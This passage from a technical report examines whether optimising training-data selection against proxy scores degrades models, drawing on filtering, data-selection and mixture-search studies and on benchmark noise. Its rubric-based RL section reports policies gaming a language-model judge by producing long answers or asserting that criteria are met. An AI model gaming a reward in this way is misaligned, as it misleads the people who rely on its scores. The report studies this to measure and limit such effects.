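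Recipe developers can check the downstream score more easily than developers in the setting that Gao and colleagues imitated. A benchmark score for a small model takes an hour or two of GPU time, so they can measure some recipes along the way and notice if the score starts to fall. They can also use the measurements to correct the predictor, as Liu and colleagues' system does, and then the curves for a fixed proxy no longer apply. The possible loss is also limited because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, whereas both of Gao and colleagues' formulas predict unlimited losses if optimisation continues long enough.

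Whether recipe search follows either formula is unknown. Testing this would require saving a recipe policy at several stages of reinforcement learning, training models on its recipes from each stage and plotting their benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues report no such series for DataChef, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cannot be fitted. The closest measured curves come from quality filtering, where filtering more strictly by a classifier's ratings can first improve and then worsen the models trained on the remaining examples.

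## Has over-optimisation been observed in training data?

The oldest evidence comes from filtering web text. Developers commonly train a *quality classifier* to tell a trusted collection of text from raw web pages, then keep the pages it rates as most like the trusted text. GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their web data this way. The classifier's score serves as a prediction of how useful a page will be for training, and a stricter filter optimises harder for that score.

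### Gao's filtering experiment

Leo Gao, who later led the reward-model study described above, tested whether stricter filtering keeps helping. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained a classifier to distinguish OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, from unfiltered pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. He copied GPT-3's filter, which draws a random threshold $\tau$ for each page from a Pareto distribution and keeps the page if $\tau > 1 - s$, where $s$ is the classifier's score. For a Pareto distribution that starts at zero, a page survives with probability

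$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha},$$

so a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. At $\alpha = 1$, a page that scores 0.9 survives 91% of the time and one that scores 0.1 survives 53% of the time. At $\alpha = 8$, the figures are 47% and 0.6%.

Gao used six filter settings, which discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of documents. For each setting, he filtered enough raw text to keep 40 GB, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it, and tested the model on 13 tasks. Every model had the same amount of text, so a shortage of data cannot explain any differences between them.

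Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks were too noisy to show a trend or stayed near chance. On most of the others, accuracy also rose and then fell, with peaks at different settings. The strictest filter was not the best for almost any task. The error bars account only for the choice of test questions, not for differences between training runs, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

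The optimisation pressure was modest. A filter that keeps a fraction $k$ of pages moves the distribution of pages by at most $\ln(1/k)$ nats. Discarding 93% therefore moves it by at most 2.7 nats per page, about the same as choosing the best of 32 answers (2.5 nats).

### Noise or bias?

Gao attributed the fall to regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for high scores favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. But his follow-up test suggests a different cause. He trained a second classifier to tell books from OpenWebText and applied it to each filtered dataset. The share of book-like text should have risen if the filter favoured good writing in general, because it would have removed junk pages, which look nothing like books, and fallen if the filter favoured pages like those in OpenWebText2.

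The share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling the abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers, also disappeared, starting at a looser filter setting. Results on related tasks got worse later. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, results dropped after the filter had discarded roughly another 20% of documents.

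A systematic bias towards one kind of text explains both the missing books and the different peaks for different tasks better than noise does. If the errors were normally distributed, quality should have kept rising. If they were large enough to dominate the scores, strict filtering would be like choosing pages at random, and the share of book-like text would have returned to its unfiltered level instead of falling below it. The pattern is closer to extremal Goodhart. Across the whole web, resemblance to OpenWebText2 mostly separates articles from spam. Once the spam has gone, filtering by the same score favours articles over novels and medical abstracts, which are also useful.

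The follow-up test is limited, however, because the second classifier learned to distinguish books from OpenWebText, so a dataset that becomes more like OpenWebText will look less like books almost by definition. Gao also did not put the missing text back to see whether accuracy recovered. Bias fits the results better than noise does, but the experiment does not prove that the missing text caused the fall in accuracy.

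### Why classifier filtering helps

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) examined the same method with five trusted collections. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results without repeating any text. Stricter filtering generally kept improving accuracy on ARC Easy, the school science benchmark, for four of the five collections. For the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected pages had become too specialised.

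The models did not improve because their training data had become more like the trusted text. An ideal classifier ranks each document $x$ by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

which is high for documents that are common in the trusted collection *and* rare on the web. Suppose that encyclopedia articles make up 10% of the trusted text and 5% of the web, and that worked solutions make up 1% and 0.1%. The classifier prefers worked solutions, with a ratio of 10 against 2, although encyclopedia articles are ten times as common in the trusted text.

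Nait Saada and colleagues saw the effect in the models' loss on the trusted text itself. For four of the five collections, the loss fell and then rose as filtering became stricter, and for two of them, strict filtering gave a higher loss than no filtering. The researchers then divided one trusted collection into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering kept reducing the loss on the highest-scoring tenth but sharply increased it on the lowest-scoring tenth. The benefit on benchmarks seems to come from moving away from typical web text, which is noisy.

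Most of the filters had passed their peak for predicting the trusted text, but most had not yet passed their peak for accuracy on ARC Easy. Whether this counts as over-optimisation therefore depends on which of the two is the goal.

Another experiment applied the method twice. The team first kept the 20% of web text most like OpenOrca, a collection of questions with AI-written answers. They then trained a new classifier with that 20% as the trusted collection, and kept the 1% of web text with the highest scores. A model trained on this 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. This filter was stricter than any of Gao's, so no particular level of strictness is always harmful.

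Nait Saada and colleagues divided web text into bands by OpenOrca score, trained a model on each band and tested every model on every band. A model trained on a middling band predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5% did. They suggest that the middling pages may be more varied.

The best share of the data to keep differed across training compute budgets, but the team saw no clear trend after allowing for noise. A developer therefore cannot use these results to choose a filter for a larger model.

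They also found that one classifier had learned to score short text higher, because the OpenOrca examples it trained on were shorter than most web pages. Changing which OpenOrca examples it trained on did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the web pages in the classifier's training data were short as well, so that length no longer separated the two groups. The team trained new language models after trying to remove the bias and plotted their benchmark results, but did not claim an improvement. This is good evidence that a quality score can reward an irrelevant feature, but it does not show how much the bias harmed the models.

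### When no filter is best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether developers need filters at all when they have plenty of compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Contains common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
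| Classified as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the three above and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, repeating the data many times where necessary. For each run, they measured the average loss on three other collections of text, including educational web pages. They wanted to find out which dataset could give the lowest loss with unlimited compute.

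The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little compute, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had 330 million parameters or more and enough training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss overall. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. Benchmark scores showed roughly the same pattern with more noise.

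Even deliberately damaged text could help. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words shuffled, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. This made small models worse, but after about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these additions than with none. A shuffled sentence about Paris and France still contains both words, so the model can learn that they are connected.

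To test whether the result would hold at a larger scale, the team compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Larger samples needed more training before unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the smallest sample but ten over the largest. Extrapolating to a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, at least 24,000 times larger than these samples, they estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for today's largest training runs. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited, as it was in every recipe experiment described so far.

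These results count against strict filtering, but they are not clear evidence of Goodhart's law. DCLM-Baseline kept only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so a large model had to be trained on the same tokens hundreds of times. With 100 million tokens, DCLM-Baseline still did worse than the unfiltered sample, but the unfiltered sample was more than six times as large. Gao's models were all trained on 40 GB of text, so his result is better evidence that the classifier chose the wrong pages.

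Mohri and colleagues also give a simple theory of when a filter improves an answer. Suppose that a large model's probability for an answer equals the share of relevant training examples that support it, counting more relevant examples more heavily. If the correct answer has probability $P$ before filtering, then afterwards it has probability

$$P' = \frac{P}{P + (1-P)\,q}, \qquad q = \frac{\text{share of wrong examples kept}}{\text{share of correct examples kept}}.$$

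If $P = 0.9$, a filter that keeps 10% of the wrong examples and 50% of the correct ones has $q = 0.2$ and raises the probability to 0.98. If the filter instead keeps only 2% of the correct examples, $q = 5$ and the probability falls to 0.64. The second case could occur if a strict filter removed nearly all the text on a subject, as Gao's filter may have done with medical abstracts.

The theory also suggests that there is often little to gain from filtering. In a small check, a language model classified web pages that matched keywords from astronomy questions. On average, 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, so most of the relevant evidence was already correct.

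### Selecting instruction data

Data for supervised fine-tuning is closer to what DataChef produces. Many researchers have proposed scores for picking the best 10,000 or so examples from a larger collection. A natural way to test a score is to compare the examples it picks with a random selection.

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared selection methods with random selection in more than 60 configurations, using four source datasets and four benchmarks. One of the methods, AlpaGasus, asks GPT-3.5 to grade each example from 1 to 5, which makes it a judge-based predictor like DataChef's verifier. No method beat random selection consistently across the benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares two models' answers, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. DEITA combines a quality score with a check for variety. The methods' rankings also changed with the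 number of examples selected. On one dataset, the best method for choosing 5,000 examples was the worst for choosing 10,000.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports a similar result for selections of 10,000 examples from large, varied collections. No method consistently beat the average of five random selections by more than one percentage point, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With only five random runs, a small real advantage could go undetected.

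A score that does no better than random selection is a weak predictor, but that alone does not show over-optimisation. For that, the results must get worse as the pressure increases. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, provide such a test. They always selected 10,000 examples for each task, but from a pool of either 200,000 or 5.8 million. The larger pool let each method choose 1 example in 580 instead of 1 in 20. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model, and averaged its scores on seven tasks:

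| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | −3.8 |
| Instruction difficulty (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 | −2.9 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | −0.5 |
| Similarity to target questions (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | −1.1 |
| Similarity to target questions (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | +4.3 |
| Similarity to target questions (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 | +4.1 |
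| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | −0.2 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | −1.1 |

Differences of about one point mean little, since balanced random selection also lost 1.1 points and most methods were run only once. The first two methods had larger drops, but both already did worse than random selection when selecting from the smaller pool. Stronger selection therefore made poor predictors do more harm, but these results do not show that it makes a good predictor harmful.

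RDS+ improved with the larger pool. It compares the model's internal representation of each training example with those of sample questions from the target task, so its score depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. A larger pool helps when a higher score still means a more useful example, even among the highest-scoring ones.

The same method can also do harm if the target questions represent the real goal poorly. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 training examples for Llama 3.1 8B by their similarity to Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests to chatbots. Compared with a model trained on a balanced random selection, the resulting model scored higher on AlpacaEval (84.5 against 72.4) but lower on TydiQA, a test of questions in several languages (49.4 against 68.8). Its average over seven tasks was also lower (67.3 against 74.7). When they selected examples by similarity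 to sample questions from the seven tasks instead, the average was 76.1.

### What happens when a judge becomes the reward

Filtering applies a fixed score to a fixed pool, whereas a recipe policy changes over many rounds in response to its judge. The best measurements of this process come from studies of *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to answer open-ended questions. A language model checks each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. The policies in these studies write answers rather than training data, but the reward has the same basic design as DataChef's.

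In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models for 600 steps with GRPO, the algorithm used for DataChef. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. In medicine, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

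The stronger judge's scores declined at all three model sizes:

| Model size | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

Each peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so it is probably slightly too high by chance. That could account for part of the 3-to-5-point declines in medicine, but not for the declines of 16 to 22 points in science. The stronger judge could also be biased. As Yang, Guo and colleagues point out, a constant bias would shift all its scores equally and so wouldn't cause a decline, but a bias that grew as the answers changed could produce the same curve.

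In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge, again GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which DataChef also uses as its verifier. Three frontier models from different companies formed a reference panel. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

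The team then took the criteria that a judge had newly accepted since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier, and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

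This is encouraging for DataChef, but a judge that applies its rubric well can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the later answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

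A simple equation separates the possible errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score for an answer $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ the judge's combined biases and $\epsilon$ random noise. On this account, reward hacking happens when training increases the average of $B$. A policy cannot learn to produce random noise, because noise favours different answers each time. It can learn to produce anything that the judge consistently overrates, such as long answers or confident claims to have met the criteria.

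### How close is this to a recipe policy?

In filtering experiments, researchers train models on the selected data and so measure the right outcome, but the optimiser can only accept or reject existing documents. Mixture search gives the optimiser more freedom, because it adjusts many weights at once. In *Olmix*, the mixture with the lowest predicted loss produced a worse model than a mixture chosen with a KL penalty. Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses nearly the same optimiser and reward as DataChef, but nobody trains a second model on the answers it produces.

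Chen and colleagues did not plot DataChef's downstream scores against reinforcement-learning steps, so over-optimisation by a recipe policy remains an inference from these related cases.

A recipe policy is probably more vulnerable than a filter if training continues long enough, because a filter can exploit a judge's mistake only as often as the pool contains examples that trigger it. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a certain kind of worthless example, and 1 in 1,000 examples in a pool of 200,000 are of this kind. A filter can find at most 200 such examples, or 2% of a dataset of 10,000, which would inflate the average grade by no more than 2 points out of 100. A script that generates new examples could fill the whole dataset with them and inflate the average grade by up to 100 points.

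A filter that keeps 1% of documents can make any kind of document at most 100 times as common, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is at most 4.6 nats. A script that writes new text has no such limit, because it can produce documents that never occur in the sources, and nobody can have checked the judge on those documents beforehand.

Rewriting also makes causal Goodhart more likely. A filter using the classifier that preferred short text could choose short pages, some of which are good. A rewriting script could raise the classifier's score by cutting every page off after a few sentences.

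Writing new data can also improve a recipe, for instance when a script turns forum posts into questions in the benchmark's format. DataChef's verifier blocks some obvious tricks by checking that each answer is complete and correct, but a script could still get the maximum score by generating thousands of easy, near-identical questions.

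## What does success on held-out tasks show?

The main evidence that a recipe policy has learned something useful, and not just how to exploit its judge, is its performance on held-out tasks. DataChef was tested on six such tasks, and what the results show depends on what Chen and colleagues held out and on who or what scored the recipes.

### What experimenters can hold out

To hold something out is to keep it away from training so that it can serve as a test later. Experimenters can do this with much more than benchmark questions:

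| Held out | Claim that a good result supports | Did DataChef's tests include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The trained model can answer new questions, not just ones it has seen | Yes: the team checked that no source overlapped with the benchmark |
| Benchmarks in a familiar field | The policy can write recipes for a new benchmark in a field it trained on | Yes: PHYSICS, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench |
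| Whole fields | The policy can write recipes for an unfamiliar field | Yes: ClimaQA, OpenFinData and CHID |
| Base models | The data helps more than one kind of model | No: every recipe was for Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Model sizes | A recipe that works on a small model also works on a larger one | No |
| The predictor | The recipes are good by some standard other than the predictor's grades | Yes: one trained model per task |

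If experimenters test a policy on a new benchmark or in a new field but score its recipes with the same predictor that supplied the reward, they learn whether the policy transfers, not whether the predictor is accurate. For example, a verifier that overrates wordy answers in physics will probably overrate them as much in finance, so a policy that has learned to produce wordy answers will get high grades in every held-out field.

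Grading with a different judge is a partial test. In the rubric experiments by Yang, Guo and colleagues, a stronger judge's scores showed a decline that the training judge's scores did not. But two judges can give high scores to the same features, and only training a model on the selected data and testing it can check the predictor's validity directly.

The choice of base model matters because DataChef's verifier grades a dataset without information about which model will train on it. A set of easy physics questions gets the same grade for a 1.7-billion-parameter model as for a 70-billion-parameter one, but it may teach the small model a lot and the large one nothing.

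### DataChef's six tasks

DataChef's policy transfers well to most of the held-out tasks. The average verifier score rose from 22.3 out of 100 for the untrained Qwen3-32B to 64.0 for DataChef in familiar fields, and from 18.9 to 44.1 in new ones. The average is lower in new fields because of CHID, the Chinese idiom benchmark, where DataChef's recipes averaged only 7.9. They averaged 62 on the other two new benchmarks, about the same as in familiar fields.

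However, the held-out tasks are "new" only in a loose sense. The 25 training benchmarks include EarthSE, which covers earth science, a subject close to ClimaQA's. They also include C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, which at least shares a language with CHID.

Predictor validity is harder to judge. A natural comparison is with DEITA, the selection method that combines a quality score with a check for variety. Chen and colleagues applied it to the same sources after cleaning and formatting them by hand, which gave it a head start over a policy that had to write its own cleaning code. These are the benchmark scores of the resulting models, using a randomly chosen working recipe for DataChef:

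| Task | DataChef | DEITA |
|---|---|---|
| PHYSICS | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| ClimaQA | 42.1 | 38.0 |
| OpenFinData | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| CHID | 20.5 | 63.7 |
| *Familiar fields, % of best single source* | 89.3 | 70.5 |
| *New fields, % of best single source* | 75.4 | 92.4 |

DataChef beats DEITA on four of the six tasks, including two of the three new ones, yet its average in new fields is 17 points lower than DEITA's. In both new and familiar fields, a single task determines which method has the higher average. Without CHID, DataChef would lead in new fields by 98 to 93, and without AIME, DEITA would lead in familiar fields by 97 to 95. Across all six tasks, the two methods are nearly level, at 82 and 81.

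DataChef did poorly on CHID because its policy failed to transfer. The result isn't a sign of over-optimisation, since the verifier correctly gave these recipes very low grades. Over-optimisation would produce high verifier grades and a poor benchmark score.

### How much six tasks can prove

If DataChef and DEITA were equally good, each task would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least four wins in six tosses is

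$$\frac{15 + 6 + 1}{64} \approx 0.34,$$

so four wins are no evidence that DataChef is better. Five wins would have a probability of 0.11. Only six out of six, with a probability of 0.016, would meet the usual 5% standard. This calculation is called a *sign test*. It ignores the size of each win, so a lead of 0.7 points on OpenFinData counts as much as a lead of 23 on AIME.

Even a perfect record would leave a lot of room for failure. Let $f$ be the share of all relevant tasks on which a policy fails. The chance that six randomly chosen tasks all succeed is $(1-f)^6$, and this falls to 5% when

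$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39.$$

Six successes out of six are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 39% of tasks. Lowering this limit below 10% would take 29 successes and no failures. With DataChef's four wins and two losses against DEITA, the limit is 73%.

These figures also hold only if the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter. Benchmarks aren't a random sample, because people build them for abilities that are easy to score. Each of DataChef's six tasks also came with 8 to 15 public datasets on the subject. None of them resembles the situation of a company that wants to adapt a model to its own insurance forms, which may have one messy data source and no benchmark.

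Another assumption is that the tasks are independent. If success on one makes success on another more likely, the second result adds less information. When $n$ results have the same variance and an average correlation $r$ with each other, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent results. For six tasks with a correlation of 0.3, this is 2.4. Adding more tasks of the same kind helps less and less, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, or 3.3 in this example.

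Benchmarks within published collections overlap a lot. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measures this with *effective dimensionality*. It splits the differences between models' scores into uncorrelated components, where component $i$ accounts for a share $\lambda_i$ of the variance, and calculates $1/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$. The result is 1 if all the benchmarks rank models in the same way, and 6 if six benchmarks produce six components with equal shares of the variance. It was 1.7 for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, in a larger collection of 54 benchmarks, only 12 could be picked before every remaining one had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already picked.

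DataChef's tasks are probably less redundant than that, since Chinese idioms and university physics have little in common. The leaderboard figures also describe differences between models of many sizes, and larger models tend to be better at everything, whereas the relevant correlation here is between the results of recipes for one base model. A correlation can change greatly with the set of models compared. Sha and Zhao show that two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, had a correlation of about +0.5 across all the models but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Nobody has measured the correlation for recipes. One reason to expect it to be positive is that the same policy, trained with the same verifier, wrote all six recipes, so any flaw it learned could affect every task.

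### Noise within one benchmark

Each score is itself uncertain. If a model answers a share $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a score of 30% on AIME's 30 problems, this is 8.4 points.

There are two sources of noise in that figure, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates. *Prediction noise* comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, since another 30 problems of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse. If $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $i$, then

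$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \overline{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

where the bars mark averages over questions. The first term on the right is the data noise and the second is the prediction noise.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise. A model that always solves the same 9 of 30 problems and never solves the others scores 30% every time, but the standard error is still 8.4 points, because a different set of problems could have contained 6 or 12 that it can solve. If the model instead had a 30% chance of solving each problem, averaging eight answers per problem would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points.

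Real models lie between these extremes. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 16 repetitions of an AIME 2024 test with eight answers per problem. The scores averaged 27.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. This standard deviation covers only the prediction noise, not the data noise. With one answer per problem, the prediction noise would be about $2.0 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 5.7$ points. The standard error formula gives a total of 8.2 points, so the data noise must be about 5.9. Averaging eight answers therefore reduced the total only from 8.2 to about 6.2 points.

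Many researchers have ignored this when publishing AIME results. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, and scores on small mathematics benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. When they re-tested several small models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, the gains on AIME 2024 were no larger than the variation in the original model's scores. The paper recommends at least 10 runs, and *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes using 50 for AIME 2025.

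Comparing two models question by question can also improve the comparison without any more runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this because both models find many of the same questions hard, and that part of the noise cancels. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if one treats their scores as unrelated. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

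Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one answer per question, the paired difference between two models typically has about the same standard error as a single model's score. On AIME, two models that score around 30% would have to differ by about 16 points for the difference to be statistically significant. DataChef's 23.3-point lead over DEITA is large enough, but its 10-point gain over the base model without fine-tuning and its 6.7-point lead over Qwen3-Next with Kimi-K2 are not.

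It is unclear how many answers per problem were averaged for DataChef's AIME scores. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues describe averaging eight, which would allow scores in steps of about 0.4 points. But ten of the twelve AIME scores in their main table are multiples of 1/30, as they would be with one answer per problem. One of the other two is an average over several models, and the other is the best single source's score of 39.6, which corresponds to 95 correct answers out of 240. It is safer to use the larger standard error for the ten scores that are multiples of 1/30.

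None of these methods removes the noise from testing a single recipe. DataChef's policy can write many recipes for the same task, and the two that the team tested on AIME scored 30.0 and 66.7. If recipe scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is only a guess, the standard error of the policy's average on AIME would be about 13 points instead of 8. Training models on ten recipes would reduce the part of this error that comes from differences between recipes from 10 points to about 3, but asking the model each question a thousand times would not reduce it.

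The expert-chosen recipes average 130.3% of the best single source, but 111% without AIME. AIME is a small benchmark, so one more correct problem would raise the three-task average by 2.8 points.

The comparison with the official Qwen3-1.7B model, the reference built on expert-curated data, is also less favourable to DataChef than it looks. Chen and colleagues list the official model's average in familiar fields as 123.3, which would put DataChef's best recipes ahead, but the three scores they print for it (20.8, 33.3 and 25.7) work out to an average of about 193.

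### AutoMixer: gains beyond the targets

The best evidence that optimising a predictor can improve held-out benchmarks comes from mixture search. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoMixer, which the company used to choose the pretraining mixture for Laguna XS.2. This coding model has 33 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token.

AutoMixer is a form of surrogate regression. Poolside's researchers trained about 60 small models, each with about 0.5 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, on different mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. They sampled these mixtures around one that they had designed by hand, $x_0$. They then fitted a separate function $f_j$ for each group of abilities, such as coding, mathematical reasoning and commonsense reasoning, to predict benchmark results from the mixture $x$. Finally, they looked for the mixture that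 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_j w_j f_j(x) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x \,\|\, x_0),$$

where $w_j$ is the importance of ability $j$ and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty for moving away from $x_0$. A hard limit on the total change in the weights kept the search within the region that the small models had covered.

To check the result, Poolside trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens of the new mixture and compared it with the hand-designed one. The table gives relative changes, so a rise from 30 to 36 would count as 20%:

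| Role in the search | Benchmark | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Crux-I (predicting a program's input) | +54% |
| | HumanEval+ (programming) | +43% |
| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +41% |
| | MBPP+ (programming) | +15% |
| | MMLU (general knowledge) | +5% |
| Held out | LiveCodeBench | +39% |
| | APTBench-4k | +35% |
| | BigCodeBench | +16% |
| Commonsense | ARC-Challenge | −6.8% |
| | WinoGrande | −1.4% |
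| | HellaSwag | −1.3% |
| | PIQA | −0.9% |

This is stronger evidence than DataChef's verifier scores in two respects. First, the results come from a trained model, so they bear on whether the predictor is valid. That model was several times larger than the ones used to build the predictor and was trained on 25 times as many tokens. Second, the gains on held-out benchmarks were about as large as those on the targets, so the search did not simply find data that resembles the target questions.

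At least two of the held-out benchmarks test programming, which was the main target, so they support a claim about new benchmarks in a familiar field. Results got worse on the four commonsense benchmarks. The three smallest declines could be noise, and the table has no error bars. The decline on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, is larger. Poolside considers these losses unsurprising given the objective, and they may well be a deliberate trade-off. If the function for commonsense reasoning predicted the losses, the predictor was right and the developers gave more weight to coding, but if it predicted no change, it was wrong. The published results don't include the predictions, so we can't tell which happened.

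The result also comes from only one setting of the penalty. With a smaller $\lambda$ and a looser limit, the search would have moved further from the hand-designed mixture, and the *Olmix* experiments show that a mixture can then perform worse despite having a better predicted score.

### When the benchmarks themselves are the target

A predictor can be right about every benchmark it covers while the model gets worse at other things. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, tests this by choosing pretraining data to resemble benchmarks. The method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), works as follows:

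1. Convert the benchmark's training questions, and a sample of 10 million web documents, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. For each question, rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise the top-scoring 10% of documents, and use it to filter the whole collection.

The team chose ten standard benchmarks, which they call Core, and 39 others that do not overlap with them, called Noncore. They filtered web text to resemble one set or the other, trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, and tested each model on both sets. DCLM-Baseline, the filter with a general quality classifier, served as a comparison:

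| Data chosen to resemble | Average on Core | Average on Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| Core benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Noncore benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Neither (DCLM-Baseline) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The Core-targeted model does best on Core, but on the other 39 benchmarks it scores about 2 points lower than the model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a gap that tests on Core alone would not reveal. The Noncore-targeted model's score of 46.4 is slightly inflated, because the team used all the available Noncore questions, including those in the test, to choose its data. This doesn't affect the comparison between the Core-targeted and DCLM-Baseline models.

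The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law. It differs from the recipe-search cases so far because the predictor was right that data resembling the Core benchmarks would raise Core scores. The Core average, however, failed as a measure of general ability. The downstream score is a proxy for what developers want, so a search that maximises it can still miss that goal.

Holding out examples would not have revealed the problem. In a smaller experiment, choosing data by its similarity to the Core test questions gave an average of 62.4, and choosing it by its similarity to the separate training questions gave 62.3. The filter had selected data that helps with this kind of question in general, so new questions of the same kind were no harder.

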